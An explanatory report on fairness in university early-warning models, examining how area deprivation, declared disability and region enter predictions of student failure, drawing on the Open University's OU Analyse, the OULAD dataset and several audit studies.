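# Deprivation, disability and region as inputs to models that predict university student outcomes: fairness risks, audits and remedies

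## What is an early-warning model, and how do these inputs enter it?

An early-warning model is a statistical model that estimates each student's chance of failing or leaving, so that university staff can act before it happens. Universities build these models in much the same way. Analysts take the records of earlier students whose results are known, identify what was associated with failure, and apply the same pattern to this year's intake. Staff then email or phone the students with the highest estimated risk.

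Some of these models use facts about a student's background. Three are particularly contested: how deprived the student's home area is, whether the student has declared a disability, and the region where the student lives. Students can do little about any of them, but a university that wants to reach disadvantaged students early has few other facts to go on before teaching starts. The model flags students whose risk passes a cut-off so that they can be offered help. It can fail students by flagging someone who was doing fine or by missing someone who needed help.

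### One record, from enrolment to a phone call

The Open University (OU), a British distance-learning university that requires no entry qualifications, has described its system, OU Analyse, in unusual detail. It began as a pilot on two introductory courses in spring 2014. By 2020 tutors on every undergraduate course had access to it, according to the Open University's *Dashboard* page, and it covered more than 150,000 students a year.

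*OU Analyse* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who is new to the OU, has no formal qualifications and signs up for an introductory course. When he enrols, the university's data warehouse holds his age, gender, previous education, the number of credits he is taking and any earlier attempts at the course. From background alone, the model estimated that such a student had an 18.5% chance of failing the next assessment, where failing means handing nothing in or scoring under 40 out of 100.

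Once the course website opens, the record also includes his clicks. With no clicks, his estimated risk rises to 64%. With 1 to 20 clicks it is 44%, and with more than 100 it is 6.3%, a tenfold difference for a student whose background has not changed. Background still matters, especially among students with no clicks. A returning woman with a higher-education qualification and no clicks had an estimated risk of 26%, compared with his 64%.

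In that early version, four models ran every week. One compared him with the most similar past students by background, another did the same by clicks, and the other two were a decision tree and a simple probability model. Students flagged by at least three models went on a list for the course chairs and the student support team, which phoned them. *Disproved predictions of at-risk students* (Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with a single, stronger model for each course. It adds up many small decision trees to estimate whether a student will hand in the next assignment, and it learns from the previous run of the same course. According to an Open University project report, tutors see the result as a traffic light: red for students predicted not to submit, amber for those who probably won't, and green for the rest.

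People then decide how to act on the predictions. Calvert (2019), in *Usage of Early Alerts Indicators on two level 1 modules*, recruited 19 mathematics and statistics tutors, who looked at the predictions two weeks before a deadline and decided which students to contact. They chose between zero and five students per group, and many said they would have contacted some of those students anyway. Tutors commonly emailed first and phoned if they got no reply. Many of the students welcomed an extension they had not asked for.

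### Counting the errors

Suppose a course has 100 students, of whom 40 will fail or leave, and the model flags 30.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail or leave | 24 | 16 (misses) | 40 |
| Succeed | 6 (false alarms) | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose 40 of 100 students fail or leave, and a model flags 30 students, 24 of whom are among those 40. The base rate, the share of a group that fails or leaves, is 40%. A miss is a student who fails or leaves without a flag, so the miss rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%. A false alarm is a flagged student who would have succeeded. The false-alarm rate is the share of succeeding students who are flagged, which is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Dividing by the 30 flagged students instead gives a different quantity. Researchers also report precision, the share of flagged students who fail or leave (24 of 30), and recall, the share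 of failing or leaving students whom the model flagged (24 of 40). Recall is 100% minus the miss rate.

Calibration is how closely the risk scores match actual outcomes, before any cut-off is applied. If a model gives 20 students a 30% risk, about six of them should fail or leave. An older OU model was well calibrated. Simpson (2006), in *Predicting Student Success in Open and Distance Learning*, compared its forecasts with the results of about 5,300 course enrolments by new students in 2002. Where it gave a 30–35% chance of passing, 31% passed, and where it gave 60–65%, 62% did. But when he turned the scores into pass-or-fail predictions, only 65% were right. Good calibration is a poor guide to how many students a given cut-off will miss.

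Universities usually set the cut-off according to what they can afford. The OU could not afford to phone all 35,000 of its new students each year, so staff concentrated on those with less than a 56% predicted chance of success. Simpson admits that such cut-offs are quite arbitrary. The 2014 pilot also limited its weekly list, to the students with the most votes. On one of its two courses, precision (the share of listed students who were correctly identified) rose from 48% at the first assessment to 86% at the fourth, while recall (the share of all the students it aimed to identify who were listed) fell from 53% to 25%.

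More recent counts also show more misses than false alarms. Hlosta and colleagues examined 38,073 predictions about first assignments on science and technology courses, all made with at least 85% confidence. The model correctly flagged 2,671 students who did not submit, but it missed 1,507 others and raised 383 false alarms, about four misses for each false alarm. It missed 36% of the students who did not submit and wrongly flagged about 1% of those who did.

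Papers in this literature differ in which outcome they count as positive, so readers need to check this before comparing false-positive rates. Hlosta and colleagues treat "will not submit" as the positive class, the outcome the model is trying to detect, so their false positive is a false alarm. Many researchers instead count "predicted to pass" as positive, so their false positive is a miss, a student whom the model expected to pass but who failed. For the same students and flags in the table above, the false-positive rate is 10% under the first convention and 40% under the second.

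Even specialists can mix up which students a measure covers. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, chose the gap between groups in the true-positive rate as their main fairness measure because they wanted the model to identify at-risk students equally well in every group. But under the coding they describe, a pass is the positive outcome, so the true-positive rate is the share of passing students the model correctly predicts will pass. The gap they report is therefore a difference in false alarms, meaning how often the model wrongly flags passing students as at risk.

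### Before the course and during it

Early-warning models can make predictions at enrolment or during a course, and the OU has run a system of each kind. One estimated before the start whether a student would pass the whole course, and the other estimates each week whether a student will submit the next assignment. Calvert puts the accuracy of the first kind at 73–75% before teaching starts, rising to around 85% once the first assignment is in and to the high nineties near the end.

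Those early figures are weaker than they look. On the statistics course in Calvert's project, predictions made before the course started were 72% accurate for new students and 76% accurate for continuing ones. About 70% of the next year's October intake passed, so predicting a pass for everyone in it would have been about 70% accurate, but would have identified none of the students who failed.

Simpson reports that nearly 40% of new OU students withdrew before the first assignment, so a model that needs an assignment mark comes too late for them. Background matters most at enrolment, when the university has little other data. Clicks and marks become more useful for prediction once they come in. In *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026) found that behaviour over time carried most of the predictive signal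 in every model they compared.

However, early predictions do not have to rely on students' backgrounds. Calvert's predictions for new students were about 70% accurate, using their choice of course, the workload they had signed up for and how often they visited the course site before the course began.

### OULAD, the dataset behind much of the research

Da Silva and colleagues ran their comparison on the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), which they call the field's most-reused testbed. Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017), in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*, describe how they built it. It holds 32,593 registrations across 22 runs of seven courses, four in science and technology and three in social sciences. A person who took two courses appears twice.

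The data come as linked tables. One lists 206 assessments and another 173,912 submissions with their scores. The largest, the clickstream, has 10.7 million rows, each recording how often one student clicked on one piece of course material on one day. The student table gives gender, age band, highest previous education, number of earlier attempts, credits, final result, and the three fields at issue here:

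- the region where the student lived during the course;
- the deprivation band of the student's home area, where the lowest band is the most deprived;
- a yes/no disability flag, which records whether the student has declared a disability.

Researchers rely on the dataset because it is free, anyone may reuse it under its licence, and it links students' backgrounds to their behaviour. The comparable open dataset of the time, from a Chinese online-course platform, did not link the two. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) includes it among the 15 standard datasets for testing whether algorithms treat groups fairly.

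OULAD has limits that matter for fairness work. Its records come from courses that ran in 2013 and 2014, so the newest are about twelve years old. Kuzilek and his co-authors compared one of the seven courses with 2015 students and found no significant difference in age, disability, education, gender, deprivation or region, but that extends the evidence by only one year. They also chose courses with a significant number of failing students, which raises the base rate. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) reports a base rate of 52.8%, or 17,208 of the 32,593 registrations. To protect privacy, they removed records with rare combinations of attributes, including region, deprivation band and disability. This removed about 15% of the original 38,239 records, so the missing students are disproportionately those with unusual combinations of attributes.

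Each research team also cleans the data differently. Le Quy and colleagues ended up with 21,562 rows, and Opoku and colleagues with 25,690. Every student in the latter sample has at least one assessment and one click, and the base rate of failure or withdrawal falls to 43%. Nearly nine in ten of the records excluded from that sample belong to students who failed or withdrew. Students who never clicked or submitted work are among the easiest to identify and the most urgent to contact, and a study that leaves them out measures its misses on a different population.

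### Three ways in

An attribute enters a model most simply as a direct input, a column like any other. Opoku and colleagues use deprivation and disability this way, which is easy because OULAD supplies both. The clearest case at a real university is the OU's older enrolment model. Simpson lists the data it could use at registration: sex, age, previous qualifications, choice of course, and socio-economic status, which the university inferred from occupation. Higher status went with better results, so lower status raised a student's estimated risk and, other things equal, the chance of a call. The model left out special-needs status because the university often collected it after registration, sometimes after the course had begun.

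It is less clear which inputs the OU's current tool uses. The background fields that its developers named in 2015 did not include deprivation, disability or region, but they gave those fields only as examples. Tutors in Calvert's project reported that the algorithm did not use disability disclosure. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, describes how the OU has more recently measured differences in the live system's errors between disabled and other students. This evidence suggests that the OU uses disability to check the model, not as an input to it.

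Australia gives the three attributes an official status that they lack in most places. ACSES (2026), a government-funded research centre on student equity, counts students of low socio-economic status, students with disability, and regional and remote students among the country's equity groups, so universities there already hold this data. The Australian Department of Education used such data in a research model of degree completion among 118,956 students who started in 2011. The model had 19 factors, including health status and support payments, and was not used to flag students. The Australian Catholic University has tested a tool that uses only enrolment information, and Times Higher Education's *AI tool uses enrolment information to pinpoint disengagement* reports that it had a success rate of up to 85% in flagging international postgraduates at risk of disengaging. International students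 fall outside the domestic equity groups, so neither example shows an Australian university using equity status in a live early-warning model.

Attributes also enter a model through proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about them. Le Quy and colleagues give the standard American example, in which a zip code reveals race. They warn that a model can stay biased after its developers delete the protected field, and that deleting everything correlated with it may make the predictions much less accurate. A partial British postcode would identify a student's region and allow a fair guess at their deprivation band.

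At the OU, Hlosta and colleagues interviewed 13 students whom the model had missed, and money troubles came up repeatedly, including one student's struggle to get an assessment for disability funding. The team decided to add student finance data to the model. That may well reduce misses, but if the finance field records support tied to low income or disability, it also brings both attributes into the model indirectly. Click data can do the same. Students whom the model had wrongly flagged told interviewers about finance that arrived late, time away from a laptop and a library computer they could book for only an hour a day. The model had treated all of this as low engagement.

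The third way is to build separate models for separate groups. The attribute determines which model scores the student, so it is not an input to any of them. Calvert's revised system had separate models for new and continuing students on each course, and accuracy for new students on the mathematics course rose from 62% to 72%. Bayer, Hlosta and Fernandez (2021), in *Learning Analytics and Fairness*, trained a model for each subgroup defined by protected characteristics. This is difficult when a subgroup is small. In the sample that Opoku and colleagues used, only 2,512 registrations are from students with a declared disability, so a model for disabled students would have an average of about 360 registrations per course to learn from.

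## What do the three inputs say about a student?

A model's training data lists the deprivation band, disability flag and region in each student's row, alongside age and previous qualifications. But the band describes the student's neighbourhood, the flag records whether the student declared a disability, and the region covers a large part of the country. Staff who read these fields as "poor", "disabled" and "remote" will be wrong about many students, and some of those mistakes lead to misses and false alarms.

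### How an area gets its deprivation band

England's official measure of deprivation is the Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD), described in *English indices of deprivation 2025* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2025). It covers 33,755 small areas, each with about 1,500 residents or 650 households on average. For each area, the compilers collect 55 indicators, such as benefit claims, pupil absence and broadband connectivity, group them into seven domains, and combine the domains using fixed weights.

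| Domain | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 22.5% | Share of people on low incomes |
| Employment | 22.5% | Working-age people involuntarily out of work |
| Education, skills and training | 13.5% | Low attainment and skills |
| Health deprivation and disability | 13.5% | Risk of early death and of poor health |
| Crime | 9.3% | Risk of being a victim of crime |
| Barriers to housing and services | 9.3% | Whether people can afford and reach them |
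| Living environment | 9.3% | Quality of homes and their surroundings |

The ministry ranks the areas by combined score from 1 (the most deprived) to 33,755, then divides the ranking into ten nearly equal groups. An area's deprivation band is the number of its group. Anyone can look up a postcode on the ministry's website, so a university that holds home addresses can add a band to every English student's record without asking the student anything. This probably explains much of the measure's appeal.

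Deprivation ranks are awkward inputs for a model because they put areas in order without measuring how far apart they are. The ministry warns that an area ranked 1,000 is not half as deprived as one ranked 500. It also notes in its statistical release that differences among the least deprived areas are less well defined, because the index measures deprivation and not affluence. An area in the least deprived band may have few people on low incomes and few on high ones. If analysts enter the band as a number from 1 to 10, they assume that every step makes the same difference to the prediction. Treating the bands as ten separate categories avoids this assumption, but the model must then estimate more quantities from the same data.

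Two areas in the same band can also have different problems. Of the 3,375 areas in the most deprived tenth in 2025, about two-thirds also rank in the worst tenth on at least four of the seven domains, but only two areas do so on all seven. One student in the lowest band may live where few people have work, and another where housing is scarce and crime is high. The ministry publishes the domains separately, and a university mainly interested in income would do better to use the income score. Unlike the combined score, it is easy to interpret, since a score of 0.38 means that 38% of the people in the area are income-deprived.

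### From the area to the student

The ministry calls the index "not a suitable tool for targeting individuals", because many deprived people live outside deprived areas and many people in deprived areas are not deprived.

Area deprivation can correctly show which groups are more likely to be poor and still misclassify many individual students. Suppose a university has 1,000 students, 200 of them from the most deprived fifth of areas. If 40% of those 200 are poor, compared with 15% of the other 800, a student from the deprived fifth is more than twice as likely to be poor. But there are 80 poor students from the deprived fifth and 120 from elsewhere, so a university that used area as its test for poverty would miss 60% of its poor students. It would also wrongly count as poor the 120 students from the deprived fifth who are not. In total it would misclassify 240 people, nearly a quarter of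 its students.

The measure misses a larger share of a university's poor students when the university recruits fewer students from deprived areas. *Using Census data to generate a UK-wide measure of disadvantage* (2022), from HESA, the UK's higher education statistics agency, covers English students aged 18 to 20 who started full-time first degrees in 2011/12. Its figures imply that about 13.5% of them came from the most deprived fifth of areas. If the invented example used that share, 71% of its poor students would live outside that fifth.

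Northern Ireland has real figures on individual students. Of 1,020 students there from the most deprived fifth of areas, HESA classed 17.9% in the top two occupational groups (managers and professionals) and 59.3% in the lower groups. It had no information on the other 22.8%. Excluding those unknowns, nearly one in four students came from a managerial or professional background.

HESA also built its own area measure from census data and compared it with the IMD. Of the English students in the most disadvantaged fifth on HESA's measure, 31% lived outside the most deprived fifth on the IMD. In HESA's *Reaching out*, about 20% of that group (4,825 of 24,745) fell outside the bottom fifth on both the IMD and POLAR4, an older measure based on how many local young people go on to higher education. A student's status can therefore depend on which index the university chose. These figures only compare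 area measures with each other, so they cannot show how many poor students each measure misses.

Some measures describe the student or the family directly. The *data catalogue* from TASO, a British research centre on access to higher education, lists two. School records show whether a pupil was ever eligible for free school meals, and HESA collects the student's own occupational class for those who start at 21 or over and a parent's for younger students. Both have gaps. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that 71% of the students in a large set of answers to school mathematics questions had no record of eligibility either way. Eligibility for free school meals also describes childhood, which is of limited use for a 45-year-old on a distance-learning course. Universities fall back on the area measure because it is nearly complete.

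It is possible to put a rough number on how much the band reveals about a student's result in OULAD. Howard (2025), in *ouladFormat R Package*, describes software for preparing the dataset and uses one science and technology course as an example. Students who failed or withdrew came more often from the lower bands. Her test of the relationship gave a chi-squared statistic of 161.74 with 27 degrees of freedom, which is far beyond chance. But the course had 6,272 registrations, and with that many records even a weak relationship passes such a test. Cramér's V converts the statistic to a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It is the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of records times one less than the number of categories in the smaller variable, here the four possible results:

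V = √(161.74 / (6,272 × 3)) ≈ 0.09

That is a weak association. The band shifts the odds slightly and leaves most of the variation between students unexplained.

Howard suggests that researchers who want funding for extra help for low-income students could cite this relationship as evidence that those students achieve less. But the table shows only that students from more deprived areas do worse, and low-income students may live in any of the ten bands. Low-income students very likely do worse too, but showing that requires data on students' own incomes.

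### Which end of the scale is deprived?

In the English index, the lowest band is the most deprived. OULAD uses the same order, but its documentation does not mention this order. Kuzilek and colleagues define the column only as the index band of the place where the student lived during the course. The bands appear as percentages, such as 30–40%, so anyone who reads them as amounts of deprivation will get the order backwards.

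Opoku and colleagues merged the ten deprivation bands into two groups, labelling 0–59% "privileged (less deprived)" and 60% or above "underprivileged (more deprived)". Because lower percentages mean more deprivation, their "privileged" group contains every student from the six most deprived tenths of areas, and their "underprivileged" group contains students from the four least deprived tenths.

The results in the dataset support the opposite reading, that the low bands are the deprived ones. Besides Howard's finding on failure and withdrawal, Dang and colleagues report that 65.3% of submitted assignments scored 70 or more in the low bands, compared with 71.1% in the middle and 74.9% in the high bands. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that students from deprived areas tend to do worse, but other British data give good reason to assume so. *Predictors and Socio-Demographic Disparities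 in STEM Degree Outcomes* (2024), a study of UK science and technology students, found that those from families of lower socio-economic status had 0.80 times the odds of a first-class degree. If the reversed coding were right, students from the least deprived areas would have the worst marks in OULAD. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, also treat the low bands as deprived, and they point out that the field describes the student's home area, not their income.

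| Study | How the authors group the bands | Size of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | All ten bands, kept separate | – |
| Hounzinhin and colleagues | Most deprived 30% of areas against the rest | 33.5% of students in the deprived group |
| Dang and colleagues | Low, middle and high | 1,171, 1,591 and 1,048 test students |
| Opoku and colleagues | 0–59% "privileged", 60% and above "underprivileged" | – |

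Even the studies that get the direction right differ in which groups they compare, so two papers can correctly report different "deprivation gaps" from the same data. Wide groups also blur the contrast. A split at 60% puts students from the poorest tenth of areas in the same group as students from areas slightly better off than average.

A reversed label does no harm to a model that only takes the band as an input, because training fits the direction to the results. It does harm when people act on the label. If a team lowers the cut-off for everyone labelled underprivileged, hoping to miss fewer deprived students, the extra phone calls go to students from the four least deprived tenths of areas, while students from the poorest areas keep the stricter cut-off. Audit results are reversed too, so the slight advantage that Opoku and colleagues report for privileged students belongs, on their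 stated coding, to students from more deprived areas. Tabulating results by band before naming any groups takes a few minutes and would catch the error.

Blank bands need the same kind of check. Le Quy and colleagues count 1,111 registrations in OULAD with no band, about 3.4% of the total. In Dang and colleagues' test data, only 3,810 of 3,965 students appear in any of the three deprivation groups. If the blanks are scattered at random, researchers lose little by leaving them out. If they are concentrated in one region, a "band missing" category acts as a proxy for that region, and deleting the blanks removes many of its students from the audit. Researchers can check this by counting the blanks in each region of their own sample.

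### The same band in another country or another year

OULAD has a single deprivation column for students in England, Scotland, Wales and Ireland, but no single index covers them all because each UK nation compiles its own. The ministry says the indices can't be compared directly because they differ in indicators, years covered and area size. HESA also treats the index as specific to each country.

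If the OU took each student's band from the index for their own nation, the lowest band covers about a tenth of the areas in every nation, however poor or rich the nation is. Comparisons on a common scale show large differences. According to The Independent's *Deprivation levels higher in Northern Ireland than rest of UK, study shows*, researchers using census answers found that nearly 28% of areas in Northern Ireland were among the UK's most deprived by poor health, compared with 23% in Scotland and 1.5% in London. A student in the third band in Belfast may therefore live in quite different conditions from one in the third band in Bristol. A model that includes both region and band can partly adjust for this, because the region term accounts for the average difference between nations. Dropping region as a precaution but keeping the band removes that adjustment.

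The ministry also revises the index, usually every three to five years. The 2025 edition has 55 indicators, up from 39 in 2019, and 20 of them are new. The ministry advises against treating successive editions as a time series. Of the areas in the most deprived tenth in 2025, 82% were also there in 2019. Between the two editions, 592 areas left that tenth. Of these, 540 moved to the next band and one moved to the eighth band. The ministry says some of these moves may come from new data and methods rather than changes in the places themselves.

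University of Greenwich's *OfS Transparency Return*, a table it publishes for England's higher education regulator, already breaks down the results of its 2023–24 and 2024–25 graduates by the 2025 index. This matters for a live system because a university might train a model on students with 2019 bands and apply it to new students with 2025 bands, and the same column would then mean different things. Recalculating the old students' bands from their postcodes solves the problem, but nobody outside the OU can do that for OULAD, which contains no postcodes.

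The university's choice of address also matters. OULAD records where the student lived during the course, while HESA's analysis uses the home before higher education. For most distance learners these are likely to be the same. But if an 18-year-old moves into a rented house near campus, their term-time address describes the area around that house instead of the area around the family home.

### Disability: who has declared, and when

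The disability flag describes the student rather than their neighbours, but it records only whether the student has declared a disability. Opoku and colleagues describe the 90% of their sample without the flag as students who do not have a disability, although the data show only that these students had not declared one. *Predictors and Socio-Demographic Disparities in STEM Degree Outcomes* uses the more careful phrase "without a known disability".

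A declared disability could be dyslexia, deafness, depression, chronic pain or many other things. One student may need extra time in exams, another captions on videos, and a third a flexible deadline when their condition unexpectedly gets worse. OULAD puts them all in one category, so a model can learn only their average risk, which may fit none of them well. The average differences are modest. In the data that Dang and colleagues used, 67.0% of submissions from students with a declared disability scored 70 or more, against 71.1% from other students. In the study of UK science and technology students, those with a declared disability had 0.82 times the odds of a first-class degree. If 30% of other students got a first, about 26% of students with a declared disability would. They also entered university with lower grades on average, which the researchers think may explain part of the gap.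 A model that already includes previous qualifications may therefore gain little from the disability flag.

Undeclared disabilities can badly distort comparisons between disabled students and others. In another invented example, 200 of 1,000 students are disabled and half of them declare it. Those who declare get support and do nearly as well as everyone else.

| | Students | Fail or leave | Rate |
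|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, declared | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Disabled, not declared | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| Not disabled | 800 | 320 | 40% |

On this course, half of all disabled students fail or leave, against 40% of the others. But the rate is 42% both for students with the disability flag and for those without it (378 of 900), so comparing these two groups would suggest that disability made no difference. A model trained on these records would give the flag no weight and would miss the students at greatest risk, who are disabled but answered "no". The error can also go the other way. If students with mild conditions tend not to mention them, the flagged group will look worse off than disabled students as a whole. A university cannot tell from the flag alone which of these is happening, and would need something like an anonymous survey to find out.

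A university may collect disability information only after registration, as the OU often did, so some students who will later declare a disability are still recorded as "no" when a model makes its enrolment predictions. OULAD gives dates for registration and withdrawal but not for the declaration. If some students declared only after they had fallen behind, their "yes" contains information that was not available at enrolment. A model's enrolment predictions would then look more accurate on OULAD than they could be in real use.

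The deprivation band also carries some information about health, since the health and disability domain makes up 13.5% of the English index. A model that drops the disability flag but keeps the band therefore still uses some of that information. It is weak evidence about any one student, because it describes the average health of about 1,500 people, and the student may be much healthier than that average.

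### What a region code stands for

OULAD has 13 region codes, ten for parts of England and one each for Scotland, Wales and Ireland. Results might differ between them for many reasons, including distance to a tutorial or library, the school system and its qualifications, fees and grants, local jobs, ethnic mix and income. A region term in a model combines all of these. It may improve a prediction, but a tutor who learns that a student's region raised the estimated risk still won't know what kind of help to offer.

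The code is hard to interpret because a region such as London can be among the most or the least deprived in the country, depending on the measure. According to HESA, almost 30% of English students from the most deprived fifth of areas lived in London before university. HESA thinks this is probably because London does worse on housing affordability, crime and living conditions. HESA's own census measure puts far more of the most disadvantaged students in the North and the Midlands, and The Independent reported that London is the least deprived part of the UK on health.

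Deprivation also varies widely within regions. The ministry finds pockets of deprivation in every English region, and 65% of local authority districts contain at least one area in the most deprived tenth, up from 48% in 2004. The most deprived area in England is on the Essex coast near Clacton, in the east of England, where only 2.65% of areas are among the UK's most deprived by health. If students from that region do well on average, a model with a region term will lower the estimated risk for a student from the Clacton area, as it does for everyone else in the region, and so will be more likely to miss that student if they need help. In Northern Ireland, 63% of students from the most deprived fifth of areas came from just two council districts (Belfast, and Derry City and Strabane), but OULAD has one code for the whole of Ireland.

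Home area can also act as a proxy for ethnicity. *Quantifying the Cross-sectoral Intersecting Discrepancies within Multiple Groups Using Latent Class Analysis* (2024) sorts small areas by the share of residents from minority ethnic groups. Of the areas where that share is at least 80%, 41.6% are in the most deprived tenth, compared with 8.6% of the areas where it is under 20%. This is a strong pattern, but the first group has only 125 areas and the second has 26,273. The same table implies that about 71% of the areas in the most deprived tenth have a minority ethnic share under 20%. Living in the most deprived tenth is therefore a poor predictor of an individual student's ethnicity, though it could be considerably better when combined with a region code for a large and diverse city.

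Australia's official categories separate some of the factors that British region codes combine. The government classes a student as having low socio-economic status if their home area falls in the bottom quarter on an index of residents' education and occupation. It separately classes places by remoteness, from major cities to very remote areas, based on road distance from towns of various sizes. The remoteness class clearly indicates access to services, so a university could respond to it with travel money or online tutorials. The socio-economic measure has the same weakness as the English one, since it counts a doctor's child in a poor suburb as disadvantaged and leaves out a cleaner's child in a rich one.

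The three fields are crude separately, but together they come close to identifying people, so Kuzilek and colleagues deleted rare combinations from OULAD. Ten deprivation bands, 13 regions, two disability values, two genders, three age groups and five levels of education make 7,800 possible combinations, or about one for every five students in the original data. The team required at least five records to share each remaining combination, and also made the deprivation and age bands coarser. Only about one registration in ten has a declared disability, so combinations that include one are rarer, and the deletions probably removed a larger share of disabled students than of others.

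## Do the inputs make predictions more accurate?

Even a crude measure is worth having if it helps a model find students it would otherwise miss. Researchers test this by training the same model on the same students with and without the background fields and comparing the results. In most of these experiments, the fields hardly improve predictions once the model has marks or records of online activity. There is much less evidence about predictions made at enrolment, when the fields are most likely to help.

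### With and without the background fields

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) ran the largest of these experiments, on 93,457 residential students and 24,198 students on fully online degrees at a large American public university. They predicted which students would not return a year after starting, using 58 facts available after the first term, such as grades, course load and high-school results. Four of the 58 were background attributes: gender, underrepresented ethnic minority status, first-generation college status and high financial need. They trained the models on earlier intakes and tested them on students who entered in autumn 2018.

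| | Online, with the four attributes | Online, without | Residential, with | Residential, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Miss rate | 32.7% | 32.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 17.6% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With 6,939 online students in the test, the method used could detect only changes in accuracy of about 1.4 percentage points or more, so a small gain remains possible, but it would not matter much in practice. About 2,800 of those students left, and cutting the miss rate by 0.2 points would mean finding about six more of them. The residential model misses nearly half the students who leave, which is a bigger problem than its choice of inputs.

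*Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?* (Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues, 2023) used three years of dropout data from one programme at a large Australian university. It also found that including protected attributes had a marginal effect on accuracy. The paper adds that the effect depends on how closely an attribute is related to the outcome, so a programme with wide gaps between groups might get a different result.

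Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment most relevant to deprivation, disability and region in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* (EDM stands for educational data mining). They used four public datasets, including OULAD. From OULAD they took the 22,437 registrations of students who stayed to the end, and predicted whether each would pass or fail. The background fields were region, deprivation band, disability, gender, age band and previous education. The study data were assignment marks, credits, earlier attempts, and clicks and visits for 20 types of web page. The table shows results for XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and did at least as well as a simpler model in nearly every case.

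| Dataset | Measure | Same guess for everyone | Background only | Study data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | F1 (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 12,411 engineering students, Colombia | Typical error in exam score (lower is better) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| 1,044 secondary-school records, Portugal | Typical error in a grade out of 20 (lower is better) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
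| 480 school pupils, mostly from Kuwait and Jordan | F1 (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. On OULAD, guessing that everyone passes scores 0.81 even though it misses every failing student, and the six background fields alone do no better. The paper describes its F1 as an average over both outcomes, but a model that never predicts a fail can't score more than 0.5 on that measure, so the 0.81 must come from counting a pass as the outcome to detect. This makes the two scores of 0.91 weaker evidence than they look, because two models can have the same F1 for passes and still miss different numbers of students who fail.

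The experiment also leaves out everyone who withdrew, nearly a third of OULAD's registrations. An early-warning system is meant to reach those students too, and the figures don't show whether region, deprivation or disability would help find them.

Earlier OULAD studies had similar results. In their review, Cohausz and colleagues describe one by Tomasevic and colleagues (2020), in which adding background fields usually improved the model slightly, and never by much once it had marks or activity data.

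### Why the gain is so small

One reason is that the attributes are only weakly related to the outcome. Yu and colleagues tried to predict dropout from their four attributes alone, in every combination. The fit was 0.006 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall dropout rate. For deprivation bands on one OULAD course, Howard found an association of about 0.09, which is also close to the bottom of the different scale he used.

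The other reason is that marks and activity already reflect much of what the attributes would contribute. Cohausz and colleagues describe how a student with little money may take on paid work and live far from campus, which leaves less time to study and leads to less activity and poorer marks. A model that already uses activity and marks gains little from adding data on money.

Yu and colleagues tested for this overlap by trying to predict each protected attribute from the other 54 facts. Only gender could be predicted to any real extent, so they concluded that the explanation had partial support. But their test is stricter than the explanation requires. Suppose that living in a deprived area affects results only by cutting study time. A model that includes study time can then ignore the area, even though nobody could guess a student's postcode from their study hours. The explanation depends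 on whether the attribute still predicts the outcome among students with the same marks and activity.

Other OULAD work suggests that the study data do carry group differences. *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness* (Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2024) compared the share of students in each group that the model predicted would pass. Averaged over the six background fields, the lowest group's share was 79% of the highest group's when the model had the fields and 82% when it did not, so deleting them left most of the gap in place. Hounzinhin and colleagues erased the information that separates the groups from inside a model of how students progress. They found that this made the predictions worse, because largely the same information predicts what a student will do next.

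Early results can make other information redundant besides background attributes. In *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026), a study of a computing course, survey answers about motivation and earlier computing experience added nothing to a model that had early marks and online activity. The best version did include gender, sponsorship and whether the student belonged to a Covid-era intake, but none of these measures area deprivation, disability or region.

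### Why models use the fields anyway

Even a well-trained model usually gives weight to background fields that add nothing to its accuracy. In the OULAD experiment, the six background fields received 13% of the total weight in a logistic regression and 8% in XGBoost. In the Portuguese data, they accounted for 26% of XGBoost's feature importance, although adding them slightly increased its error.

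Training looks for accurate predictions, and when background and study data overlap, many different sets of weights are about equally accurate. Nothing in the process favours the set that leaves background out. The choice still matters to individual students, as an invented example shows. Two models flag any student who scores 20 points or more:

- Model A gives 10 points for each missed task.
- Model B gives 8 points for each missed task and 12 points for living in a deprived area.

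A student from a better-off area who has missed two tasks scores 20 on model A and 16 on model B. A student from a deprived area who has missed one task scores 10 on A and 20 on B. Suppose there are 100 students of each kind and half of each group fail. Model A flags only the first group, so it makes 50 correct flags, raises 50 false alarms and misses the 50 failing students in the second group. Model B flags only the second group and produces the same counts, so the two models are equally accurate but would direct help to different students.

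Yu and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Adding the four attributes left accuracy unchanged but reordered the students by risk. Among the online students, those with high financial need fell by an average of 60 places in a risk ranking of nearly 7,000, and the others rose by about 105. The team counts this as a small improvement in fairness because the model rates a disadvantaged group slightly less harshly. But if a university phones the students it flags, those with high financial need also become slightly less likely to get a call.

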